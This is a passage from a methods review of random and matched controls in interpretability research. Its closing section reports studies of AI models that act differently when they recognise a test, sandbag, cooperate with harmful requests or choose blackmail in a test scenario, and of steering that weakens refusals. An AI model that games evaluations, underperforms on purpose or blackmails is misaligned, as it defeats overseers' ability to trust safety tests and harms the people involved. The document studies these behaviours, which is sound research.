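On average, shuffled directions have almost no effect in Raj's experiments but produce most of the real effect in the Llama-3.2-3B test. This is partly because Raj's experiments add the direction, while the Llama test erases it. Adding −v instead of v tends to reverse the effect, so opposite directions cancel in an average. Erasing the component along −v is the same as erasing it along v, so nothing cancels. In the simplest case, where only the component along the real direction matters, erasing a shuffled direction whose cosine with the real one is .8 or −.8 would produce .8², or 64%, of the real effect.

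| | *SteerCheck* | Raj | *What Would Falsify It?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Adds a vector | Adds a vector, towards and away from the behaviour | Erases or replaces a component |
| Dose of shuffled directions | Matched by KL divergence | Matched by length | Measured afterwards |
| Shuffles per comparison | 320 | 20 | 3 |
| Main comparison | Rank of the real effect | Average effect | Share of the real effect reproduced |

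The answer formats also differ. Raj's score depends on the answer's meaning rather than its letter, so a general preference for one letter should largely cancel if the letters are balanced. In the anti-sycophancy pairs, "No" is always on the same side, so a shared "No" component could raise both the real vector's effect and its similarity to the flipped vectors.

The consistency of the contrast pairs may matter most. When the pairs have nearly identical differences, the sign-flipped vectors point almost exactly along or against the real one, so the real vector stands out less than it would if the differences varied. This could explain why the real vectors exceeded the shuffled ones much more often on Llama 2 than on Llama 3.1. Calculating A for each of the 109 combinations would test this without another steering run.

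## Random heads and random circuits

A researcher can draw other heads from the same network as a control for a set of attention heads, without generating artificial vectors. The comparison still requires the chosen heads to be exchangeable with the drawn ones. In a randomly initialised network, symmetry guarantees this for units in the same layer if nobody chooses them based on what they do, but researchers nearly always choose heads on that basis.

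### Exchangeable units

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this symmetry in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to test whether two models started from independent random weights or one descends from the other. They work with the layers between attention layers. Each of these layers computes D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux), where x is the hidden state, G, U and D are weight matrices, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Hidden unit i consists of row i of G, row i of U and column i of D. The layer adds up its units' contributions, so reordering the units doesn't change the output.

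1. Before training, every unit's weights come from the same distribution, so reordering the units leaves the distribution of the network unchanged.
2. Common training methods such as gradient descent and Adam apply the same rule to every unit. Training from reordered weights therefore produces the same network with its units reordered.
3. A trained network and its reordered copies therefore have the same distribution, and nobody has to train the copies.

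To compare models A and B, the researcher measures how similar their weights are, unit by unit, then randomly reorders A's units and measures again. If B started from independent weights, A's real order should match B no better than a random order, and the p-value is exact. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, A's unit 17 still resembles B's unit 17, and reordering destroys the match. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. Comparing the models' predictions was less reliable. CodeLlama is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of the first Llama, which was trained independently.

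Someone could hide a copied model from this test by shuffling its units after fine-tuning. This would remove the test's power without raising its false-positive rate.

Attention heads in one layer have the same symmetry, because the layer adds up their contributions too. If several heads share keys and values, the symmetry covers only swaps of whole groups and swaps of heads within a group. If a researcher picks head 7 of a 12-head layer before seeing the trained network, and that head turns out to have the largest effect in its layer, the p-value is exactly 1/12.

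The symmetry also means that a head's number in one training run doesn't predict its role in another. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small model six times from different random seeds to retrieve a codeword from earlier in a text. One run relied on heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of the first layer. In another run, the method picked out heads in the last two layers, but removing the first-layer heads with those same four numbers cut accuracy from .526 to .251. Xu concludes that both runs use these heads. But a layer of 16 heads has 1,820 possible sets of four, and symmetry gives no reason for independent runs to settle on the same one. Accuracy may have dropped because removing any four first-layer heads would damage the second run. The experiment could not test this because its random control heads came from the last two layers.

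### Depth, specialisation and selection

Heads in different layers are not symmetric, because later layers take the output of earlier ones as input. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) compared audio language models with the text models they were built on. For each model, Das ranked the heads by how closely their attention follows the speaker or passage that a question refers to, then counted how many of the top 100 the audio and text models shared. For Ultravox, which has 1,024 heads, two random sets of 100 would share about 10. If one set is random but has as many heads in each layer as the real set, the expected overlap rises to about 20, because the relevant heads concentrate in the middle layers. The real overlap was 71, well above both figures. Layer matching would have changed the conclusion if the overlap had been 18, which is well above 10 but no higher than expected for layer-matched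 sets.

Layer matching works less well when nearly all heads in a layer are important. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) selected five heads, mostly from OLMo's first layer, for the task of continuing ordered sequences. Removing them cut performance by 80.5 percentage points, but removing random heads from the same layers cut it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The drop from removing the selected heads was therefore only about 1.3 standard deviations larger than the random average. The paper concludes that any five first-layer heads are essential for processing the input, so a same-layer control gives only weak evidence of specificity in that layer.

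Training makes heads specialise, so choosing heads by a score favours the influential ones. Huang ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by how much removing each one lowered the log-probability of the correct word in a copying task. On new examples, the average drop per head was .412 for the top five, .029 for 1,000 random sets of five, and .051 for 1,000 layer-matched sets. None of the random or layer-matched sets reached .412, so p = 1/1001 in both comparisons. The ranking was almost the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation .974), which rules out luck in the choice of examples. However, the chosen heads were never exchangeable with random ones, because Huang had picked them for being influential.

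A better test of specificity subtracts the damage that the same heads do on another task. With arithmetic as the other task, the difference was .139 for Huang's five heads and .011 for random sets (p = .078). In a larger rerun, planned in advance, the difference for the five heads was .056 (p = .274). Four of the five are in the first two layers, so a plausible explanation is that they matter for many tasks. The selected heads in the smaller DistilGPT2 passed this test (p = .001), so the failure may not generalise.

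### One draw from a long-tailed distribution

Many studies compare the chosen heads with a single random set. Suppose a network has 1,000 heads, of which 10 are critical to a task and the rest make no difference. The chance that a random set of 20 contains no critical head is

(980/1000) × (979/999) × … × (971/991) ≈ .82

About 18% of random sets therefore contain at least one critical head, and about 1.6% contain two or more, so most draws have no effect and a few cause serious damage.

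Suppose a researcher's chosen set of 20 heads contains exactly one critical head. That set would do more damage than a single random set 82% of the time, although its p-value against the full distribution is about .18. Five random sets would all be harmless 36% of the time, and twenty only 2% of the time.

Counting standard deviations and assuming a normal distribution would understate the p-value. The number of critical heads in a random set has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so the chosen set lies 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The normal distribution would then give a one-sided p-value of .035, about a fifth of the true value.

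The original control removed one random set of heads from the same layers as the suspected induction heads. Xu repeated it with eight more random sets to check how much the draw mattered in three models, each with about a billion active parameters. The test measures how often the model correctly copies the token that followed an earlier match.

| Model | Accuracy with no heads removed | Original random set removed | Average over eight more sets | Range of the eight |
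|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

On Pythia 1B, removing the original random set made the model nine times as accurate. Further experiments, including removing suspicious heads from the set, found no consistent explanation. On OLMo 1B, the original random set was typical.

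Removing the 11 suspected induction heads from Pythia reduced accuracy to zero, lower than removing any of the nine random sets did. This supports the direction of the claimed effect, but nine random draws cannot give a p-value below .10.

Xu recommends at least five random sets when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one adequate when the effect is small. But a single small effect does little to rule out a long tail. In the example with 10 critical heads, 82% of random sets have no effect, so one draw will probably miss the sets that do.

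Das found the same contrast between models. Das pushed the attention of 100 heads towards one of six speakers in a recording and measured how often the model described that speaker. Five layer-matched random sets of heads succeeded on 13.3% to 15.8% of trials in Qwen2-Audio, but on 0.8% to 65.0% in Ultravox. A researcher who drew only one set on Ultravox could have concluded, depending on the draw, that random heads have no influence or that they work most of the time. Das warns that a comparison with one draw can even have the wrong sign.

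### Steering and necessity in a vision-language model

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, compared discovered heads with many random sets on two different tests. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images. Researchers usually find its "visual" heads by measuring how much attention each head pays to the part of an image that a question refers to. Kadir and Sonntag varied three choices in this measurement:

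- the question, which identified the target by position ("the third panel") or by description ("the truck");
- the tokens whose attention they measured, which were the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the answer;
- the images, which were comic panels or photographs.

This gave 12 scores, and they took the top 100 heads from each. For each of these 12 sets, they drew 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer and none of the discovered heads.

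The steering test uses a grid of four pictures. It forces the heads to attend to one picture and measures the probability of the correct answer. The score is that probability when the heads point to the correct picture, minus the probability when they point to a wrong one. The necessity test instead stops the heads from attending to the image at all. Its score is the resulting fall in the probability of the correct answer when the image shows the answer, minus the fall when it does not. Both tests used 400 items. Five of the 12 sets illustrate the results:

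| Images, question, tokens measured | Steering score | Average steering score of random sets | Steering p | Necessity score | Necessity p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics, position, last token | −.003 | −.039 | .43 | −.009 | 1.0 |
| Comics, description, last token | −.303 | .303 | 1.0 | .002 | .38 |
| Comics, description, question tokens | .173 | −.086 | .14 | .116 | .004 |
| Photographs, position, question tokens | .169 | −.056 | .24 | .036 | .048 |
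| Photographs, description, question tokens | .148 | .147 | .43 | .126 | .004 |

No discovered set steered significantly better than its random sets, and the lowest of the 12 p-values was .14. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −.34 to .84. A discovered set with a score of .15 could therefore look highly specific or worse than random, depending on which random set was drawn. The two studies whose scores Kadir and Sonntag examined had each used a single random set.

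In the necessity test, random sets scored close to zero, and each of the four sets based on the question tokens beat all 20 random sets drawn for it. But with 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is too large to be significant after correction for 12 tests. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random sets for each of the two strongest candidates. Both candidates beat all 250, by 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations, and the corrected p-value was 12/251, or .048, the lowest possible with 250 draws.

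A narrow null distribution can also make a trivial effect statistically significant. In a version of the necessity test that hid only one picture in the grid, two sets of heads based on the last token scored .004 and .001. Each scored higher than all 100 of its random sets, because those scored almost zero. The maximum possible score was .716, so these heads accounted for less than 1% of the attainable effect.

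The failure to find specific steering applies only to the strength Kadir and Sonntag used. They added 10,000 to the attention scores for the target picture and subtracted 10,000 from the scores for the others, before the network converts the scores into weights. This puts nearly all of a head's attention on the target, whatever the head would normally do. In a pilot they added only 3, which multiplies a token's weight by about 20 before rescaling. With this smaller change, the two sets from the 250-draw test scored .869 and .789, while their random sets averaged −.103 and .204. The discovered sets beat all five random sets, but five draws cannot give a p-value below 1/6.

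Kadir and Sonntag also illustrate a problem with confidence intervals. On 11 other tasks, one discovered set had an average steering score of .139 and one random set had .102, or 73% as much. The difference was .037, with a 95% confidence interval of .025 to .049 and a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Because these figures come from 880 items but only one random set, they show that this set steered less well but provide almost no evidence about random sets in general. For that claim, the sample size is the number of sets, just as it is the number of documents when each document contributes many tokens. Das avoids the problem by not giving confidence intervals for differences between a fixed set and a random control.

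### Tests for whole circuits

A circuit specifies components and the connections, or edges, between them. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace the inputs that would arrive along edges outside it with either zeros or activations from a corrupted prompt. A circuit is faithful if its score on a task is close to the full model's.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposed five tests that helped bring formal hypothesis testing to this area.

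| Test | What varies at random | Null hypothesis | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The prompts | The circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts | Not rejected |
| Independence | The matching of the full model's scores to prompts | The scores of the network without the circuit are independent of the full model's scores | Not rejected |
| Minimality | A path added to the circuit, from which one new edge is removed | Removing the edge under test changes the score more than removing over 90% of such added edges | Not rejected for any edge |
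| Sufficiency | Circuits assembled from random paths | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | The circuit that the researcher removes | Removing the real circuit does more damage than removing at most 90% of random circuits | Rejected |

The sufficiency and partial necessity tests treat the real circuit as fixed and estimate what share of random circuits it beats, so they don't require it to be exchangeable with the random ones. The researcher draws the random circuits independently, so the number beaten follows a binomial distribution however the real circuit was chosen. With 100 random circuits, the real one must beat at least 96 to establish at the 5% level that it beats more than 90% of the population.

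In the other three tests, a circuit passes when the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, so low power makes a circuit more likely to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure power for the equivalence and independence tests.

They applied the tests to six known circuits. Two were synthetic, in small transformers compiled from known programs, and both counted as passing equivalence, independence and minimality. The other four came from trained models. One was for induction and one for completing the documentation of Python functions ("docstring"). The last two were in GPT-2 small, one for predicting "Mary" after "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" (indirect object identification, or IOI) and one for completing a date range with a later year ("greater-than").

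None of the four circuits passed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit came closest, outscoring the full model on 24% of prompts, against 3% to 10% for the others. Only the induction circuit passed the independence test. It also passed the minimality test, while the IOI and greater-than circuits failed. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the greater-than circuit's could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. The docstring results are inconsistent, because the main text describes the circuit as minimal but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the added ones.

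All four did much better against random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. This is good evidence that the published circuits are not arbitrary, although few researchers would have thought they were. The comparison also cannot distinguish among candidates that all pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random edge sets of its size.

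Removing each of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model, so all four passed the test for partial necessity. The docstring circuit no longer passed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit itself. The measure of damage is also a problem, because removing every edge in the model did less damage on the IOI and greater-than tasks than removing the circuit alone. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but not when they used zeros.

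### Shuffling scores across prompts

The independence test is an ordinary permutation test. Shi and colleagues score every prompt twice, once with the full model and once with the circuit removed, and use a kernel measure to detect any kind of dependence between the two sets of scores. They then shuffle the full model's scores across prompts and recompute the measure. Shuffling assumes that the prompts are exchangeable, so groups of related prompts could make the test reject independence too often, causing good circuits to fail.

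Even with independent prompts, the hypothesis is very strict. If some prompts are harder for reasons unrelated to the circuit, such as an unusual name, both lists of scores will reflect that difference in difficulty. The test can then correctly reject independence even though the circuit contains everything specific to the task.

A pass is also hard to interpret. The measured dependence rounded to .001 for the induction, IOI and docstring circuits, yet the p-value was .669 for induction and .01 for the other two. These dependence values may not be comparable, because the scale of the measure depends on the data. But the induction data came from only 40 text sequences, so the induction circuit could have passed because the test had low power.

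Shi and colleagues calculate the p-value as b/B and report 0.000 for the greater-than task. Phipson and Smyth warned against this formula because it can give exactly zero.

None of the five tests repeats the search that found the circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does repeat its search, but notes that its test answers a different question than the five tests do and cannot establish minimality.

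### How closely to match

Matching controls on depth rules out one rival explanation, and matching on more properties rules out more. But some properties are part of how a head produces its effect. Suppose a head's effect is its output size multiplied by the share of its attention on the relevant token. The chosen head has an output size of 3 and puts 0.8 of its attention on that token, while a typical head has an output size of 1 and puts 0.1 of its attention there.

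| Controls matched on | Effect of the chosen head | Effect of a control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither property | 2.4 | 0.1 | 24 |
| Output size | 2.4 | 0.3 | 8 |
| Attention | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Both | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1 |

The last comparison shows no difference, however important the head is. Matching on a direct measure of importance has the same result, so *ObserverBench* avoids such matching.

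Which properties to match on depends on the claim. If the claim is that the head matters because it attends to the relevant token, it makes sense to match the controls on output size but not on attention. If the claim is that the head does something beyond attending to that token, the controls should be matched on attention.

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how much the choice of controls can change a result. Removing one head of Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as removing controls with similar activation sizes. The ratio fell to 1.2 against controls with similarly large output weights, the weights that write a head's result into the hidden state. Large output weights might make any head damaging to remove, or they might be how training gave this head its influence. Across the 32 heads in the head's layer, output weights and three other properties together explained only 15% of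 the variation in damage, so the low ratio may depend on which heads happened to match.

Patching in the head's own output from another prompt can sometimes distinguish between these explanations, because it leaves the head's weights and typical output size unchanged.

In a further comparison, Kadir and Sonntag built controls by replacing each discovered head with one from the same layer and the same fifth of heads ranked by attention to images. Every set that had beaten all its layer-matched controls on necessity also beat all of these, so attention to images in general does not explain that result. On steering, four discovered sets beat all 20 attention-matched controls, although none had beaten all its layer-matched ones. Matching on attention was unlikely to make the steering test stricter, because attention to images explained only about 3% of the variation in steering among random sets.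 Also, 20 draws cannot give a p-value low enough to remain significant after correction for 12 tests.

Close matching can also use up the available heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025) compared removing heads whose attention is concentrated on a few parts of a model's reasoning with removing random heads from the same layers. When it removed 512 heads, these included more than half of the heads in some late layers. For those layers, the paper used the heads with the lowest concentration scores as controls instead of a random sample. If 60% of a layer's heads are chosen, a control set of the same size must share at least 20% of the layer's heads with the chosen set.

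The choice of pool affects the conclusion even when the pool is large enough. In Das's experiments, the heads shared by the audio and text models were enough to produce most of the steering effect. Comparing them with random heads from outside the discovered 100 suggests that being shared makes a head effective, but random subsets of the same size from within the discovered 100 did nearly as well. Shared heads may therefore work because they belong to the discovered set, and the experiments could not separate the two explanations on any of the three models.

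A researcher can also build a control set to test a specific rival explanation, instead of matching on another property. To check whether their necessity score reflected general damage from interfering with so many heads, Kadir and Sonntag tested heads that attend mostly to the first token, heads that attend mostly to text, all the heads in three adjacent layers, and random sets of 200 and 400 heads. None of these scored above .025, while the discovered set of 100 scored .125. The 100 heads that attend most to images scored −.002, although they shared 38 to 48 heads with each of the sets based on the question tokens.

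## Alignment findings under a different comparison

Claims about whether a model is safe increasingly rest on steering vectors, probes and deleted subspaces, so the choice of null model can change a conclusion about safety. In several cases, a closer comparison has overturned the original claim or supported only part of it. Nobody has yet made such a comparison for some other claims.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

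Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test overstates the model's safety. Researchers therefore try to use steering to suppress this recognition, then check whether the model behaves worse.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* tested steering on a model trained to behave differently under evaluation. The training documents described a model that adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated and made it act as if deployed. This is a useful positive control because the difference in behaviour was known to exist, but it does not establish that a similar vector is specific in a model whose deployed behaviour is unknown.

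*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes Anthropic's tests of the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used vectors built from SAE latents and from contrasting phrases about fictional and real scenarios. Steering made the model say less often that it was being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers similar tests. In a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, one intervention raised the rate of misaligned behaviour above that of the unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not above that of Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had "substantially smaller effects".

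If Anthropic singled out that intervention because its effect was the largest, the fair comparison is with the largest effect among an equal number of controls. It is also unclear what the effect means. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's overall finding that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic offers two explanations: the model may help with misuse more readily in deployment than in tests, or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse in any setting.

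The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team, which Bloom leads, repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a model with public weights. The team used a scenario that gives the model a chance to commit blackmail. Besides the intended vectors, it tested vectors built from sentences unrelated to evaluation, such as one about placing a book on the top shelf and another about placing it on the bottom shelf.

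Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary that gives no rates, reports that the book vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector that contrasted evaluation with deployment. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to none and made the model say much more often that it was in a test.

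Vectors from unrelated sentence pairs are a closer comparison than isotropic vectors because they are built the same way as the evaluation vector. Under the null hypothesis that the meaning of the sentences is irrelevant, the evaluation vector is one more vector from a sentence pair. The pairs should also be similar in other respects, such as how many words differ, and the researcher has to choose them without knowing their effects. Since the order of the sentences in a control pair is arbitrary, a one-sided test should give each control vector a random sign. A control with an equally large effect would then count against the evaluation vector only about half the time.

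The result shows that a large change in blackmail after steering is not enough evidence that evaluation awareness caused it. Evaluation awareness may still have played a part, because the book vector also changed how often GLM-5 mentioned being tested. A cleaner control would leave mentions of testing unchanged. Smith says the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations, but wants more evidence.

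Random controls had much smaller effects in Opus 4.6, which could be because the models differ. It could also be because Anthropic's controls were isotropic, which would make them as weak as the noise first used to judge SAE reconstruction errors.

Comparing two named concepts can also help test whether an effect is specific to one of them. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b with SAE directions related to scheming or sycophancy. Both sets of directions raised evaluation awareness by similar amounts, so the increase was not specific to scheming. Features unrelated to either concept might have had the same effect, so the experiment does not show that the increase was specific to these two concepts.

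Counting how often a model is aware of a test does not require steering, but the count still needs a null distribution. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model reviewed internal readouts from automated audits and gave 43% of transcripts an evaluation-awareness score of at least 6 out of 10. A score of 6 means the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. A null distribution for the score could come from pairing each transcript with readouts from another transcript and counting how often the judge still finds a connection.

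### Evaluation awareness or refusal

Steering can change safety-related behaviour without acting through evaluation awareness. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, point out that an evaluation-awareness vector may overlap with directions that control refusal. Steering would then make the model refuse less even if its beliefs about being tested did not affect refusal.

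*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines the same risk for traits with no explicit connection to refusal, such as openness and hallucination. It measures how much steering with vectors for these traits changes the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

Feng and colleagues intervened on individual neurons, which are single coordinates in the layers between attention layers. They ranked neurons by how much their activation differs between sentences of a model's reasoning that mention a test and the rest of that reasoning. They then fixed the top 5,000 at their average activation outside the test-related sentences. This reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test in their reasoning from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Fixing the same number of random neurons in each layer had little effect.

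The random neurons came from outside the 50,000 highest-ranked ones, so the comparison excluded neurons that had narrowly missed selection. Even so, the gap is too large to explain by the number of neurons or their layers. This comparison therefore supports the claim that the chosen neurons control whether the model mentions a test.

The intervention also made one model, QwQ-32B, refuse fewer harmful requests. The random-neuron control cannot show whether this happened because the model was less aware of being tested. Several other results suggest that most of it did not depend on what the model wrote about testing:

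- Refusal fell even in responses whose reasoning had not mentioned a test.
- The loss of text about being tested explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusal.
- The neurons' outputs contained a component along the refusal direction. Preserving this component during the intervention restored about half of the lost refusals, while mentions of testing stayed suppressed.

If these shares can be added together, about 40% of the fall remains unexplained. Some of it could come from evaluation awareness that the model does not express. To measure this, Feng and colleagues applied a probe after the model had read each prompt but before it began to reason. Fixing 30,000 chosen neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but fixing 30,000 random ones lowered it by 1.07, more than half as much. The spread of results across many random sets would show how unusual the 0.91 difference is.

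### An evaluation detector on unfamiliar prompts

One independent experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tested whether a direction detects evaluation awareness and whether it causes sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The direction was the difference between the model's average hidden states on prompts framed as evaluation and on prompts framed as deployment. Each question appeared in both framings, and in both a benchmark and a natural format, so that the format could not reveal the framing.

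On new questions with familiar framings, the direction had an AUROC of about .99 at layer 24. On unfamiliar framings in matched formats, its AUROC was .81, which is the headline figure. The null band for comparison was about .64, based on random directions, prompt length and format features.

The drop from .99 to .81 understates what happened at layer 24. The score at that layer fell to .635, about the same as the null band, while earlier layers did much better:

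| Layer | AUROC on unfamiliar framings |
|---|---|
| 8 | .910 |
| 12 | .898 |
| 14 | .865 |
| 24 | .635 |

The layer that looked best on familiar framings had apparently learned their wording. A permutation test on those framings would have been valid but would not have revealed this. Its null hypothesis was that the hidden states contain no information about the label, and the wording alone makes that false because it predicts the label. New framings test the more interesting claim that the direction tracks evaluation in general.

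The causal test used layer 12 because it generalised well. Moving from the strongest negative to the strongest positive steering lowered accuracy by 1.77 percentage points, less than the 5-point change set in advance as the threshold. The effect also did not differ significantly from those of 24 random directions of the same length (p = .20). At layer 24, accuracy changed by 11.3 points, but in the wrong direction.

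These results are only weak evidence that evaluation awareness does not cause sandbagging, because the steering was mild. The KL divergence on harmless prompts was about 0.001, roughly a hundredth of that in *SteerCheck*. Matching *SteerCheck* would take a steering vector about ten times as long. An effect might appear at that strength, or the model might stop answering coherently.

### Directions for harm and abstention

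Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a direction for harmfulness affects whether a model refuses. The direction appeared to flip 23% of Llama's replies in an initial experiment. It flipped none in a later control, where the 95th percentiles for random directions of equal norm were 61% and 83%.

This reverses the original finding. If the same percentiles applied to the first experiment, even a flip rate of 23% would have been unremarkable. Pushes of this size could change most replies, even in random directions. A rate above zero had seemed meaningful because people naturally assume that random directions have no effect.

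The control does not prove that the model ignores harmfulness when it decides whether to refuse. Random pushes that flip most replies may be strong enough to disrupt the decision whatever their direction, and a weaker push or one matched on KL divergence might give a different result. Harmfulness might also occupy several dimensions. In the same research programme, a moral subspace had more effect than random subspaces, so the result for one direction does not hold for every representation of moral content.

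In the work on abstention by Itai and colleagues, by contrast, isotropic random vectors had no effect, while directions built from contrasting questions changed how often the model withheld an answer. This rules out the explanation that any vector of the same length changes abstention. But many directions along which activations vary strongly might also change it, or the constructed directions might encode some other difference between the questions.

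The way Itai and colleagues built their pairs makes the latter explanation less likely. They compared directions from questions that shared a template with directions from separately collected datasets, whose questions can differ in style, length and topic. The template-matched directions were stronger for all three causes of abstention (ambiguity, missing knowledge and harmfulness). If differences in style, length or topic drove the effect, the template-matched directions should have been weaker.

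Templates cannot remove every confound. To test missing knowledge, Itai and colleagues replaced a real entity, such as *Pride and Prejudice*, with an invented one. Invented names are also unfamiliar strings of tokens, and because every pair has this difference, swapping labels within pairs would not isolate missing knowledge. A better control would use real but obscure names that the model can answer questions about.

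For their analysis of steering strength, Itai and colleagues chose the layer where positive and negative steering differed most, so the same search over layers should also be run for random vectors. This would probably not change the result if random vectors have no effect at any layer.

Steering along each direction also affected abstention for the other two causes, so Itai and colleagues infer that the three directions share a component. The steering results are more direct evidence for this than the cosines between the directions, because covariance-matched directions could have similar cosines. The broader claim that these directions are specific to abstention has not been tested against covariance-matched directions or vectors from unrelated questions.

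### A subspace behind emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* claims that misbehaviour spreads from narrow fine-tuning to unrelated questions through a set of directions that exists before fine-tuning. In the experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processes the same response after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences in hidden states define a four-dimensional persona subspace for each of four domains, including code and sports.

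The four subspaces overlap by .513 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random subspaces overlap by 4/5120, or .00078, so the observed overlap is 657 times the null value. But subspaces built the same way for style, such as formal versus casual writing, overlap by .801. The large ratio therefore shows mainly that random subspaces in 5,120 dimensions hardly overlap.

The paper argues that the comparison with style is also unfair, because formality looks much the same in any domain. It instead tests whether the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace. The two overlap by .182, far less than the persona subspaces overlap with one another, so most of the persona subspace is distinct from style. This leaves a narrower claim that the domains share a persona component that style does not fully explain, but the amount of sharing is not unusual.

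In the paper's causal experiment, removing the persona subspace from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, over 2,100 answers and three training seeds. Removing a random subspace of the same rank had 0.7% of that effect, an estimate based on a single random subspace.

Drawing more random subspaces of the same kind would probably not help much. A uniformly random subspace with k dimensions contains on average k/5120 of the squared length of any hidden state. The shared persona core has rank eight, and a random subspace of that rank contains about 0.16% on average, with 95% of such subspaces containing less than about 0.3%. Removing so little should rarely affect training. The comparison is a valid test of the hypothesis that the persona subspace is no different from a uniformly random one, but few people would expect that of any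 subspace built from real activations.

The paper describes a closer comparison but does not run it. This comparison would remove a usage-matched subspace, which the network relies on as heavily as the persona subspace. If removing such a subspace also prevented misalignment, the effect would come from interfering with training rather than from the persona. This is a real possibility because removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Measuring how well the model can still learn a harmless task would help separate the two explanations.

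The paper also compares gradients, which show how training changes the weights. It measures how closely the first update on insecure code points towards changes that make misaligned answers more probable:

| Direction of the first update | Cosine with the misaligned direction |
|---|---|
| Random direction | .0000029 |
| Insecure code | .0192 |
| Harmless chat | .0233 |
| Insecure code with the link between prompt and answer destroyed | .0316 |

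Insecure code scores more than 6,000 times higher than a random direction but lower than harmless chat. The comparison with a random direction therefore shows only that updates from real text differ from random ones, not that harmful content points the model towards misalignment.

A tighter comparison uses identical code and changes only whether the prompt presents it as educational. The update from the insecure version favoured misaligned answers more than the update from the educational version did in 69% of 75 groups of prompts (p ≈ .0001). The difference was about 7% as large as what the two updates had in common.

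That p-value comes from flipping signs across prompt groups, which requires the groups to be independent, but every group is measured against the same two updates. If prompts respond similarly to any change in the weights, even an arbitrary difference between two updates would have the same sign for most prompts. Comparing updates from random halves of one dataset would show how often this happens. After 375 training steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and those trained on educational code 4.5–8.0%, so the difference in the first update was not reflected in the models' judged behaviour.

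### Taking a vector apart

A researcher can also replace a vector with its components. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports that steering Qwen3.6-27B with a vector built from 270 contrast pairs lowered agreeableness and openness and raised Machiavellianism, as rated by another model. A reader's replication in the post's comments compared this vector with a random Gaussian vector and with separate vectors for the evaluator and the grading criterion.

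| Vector added | Agreeableness | Openness | Machiavellianism | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 84 | 34 | 19 |
| Original | 62 | 68 | 34 | 33 |
| Evaluator only | 68 | 77 | 44 | 42 |
| Criterion only | 70 | 80 | 27 | 13 |
| Gaussian | 78 | 87 | 31 | 24 |

The Gaussian vector left agreeableness and openness almost unchanged, so it does not explain the falls in those traits. It did raise power-seeking by 5 points, about a third of the original vector's 14-point increase. One random vector is not enough to tell whether 5 points is typical.

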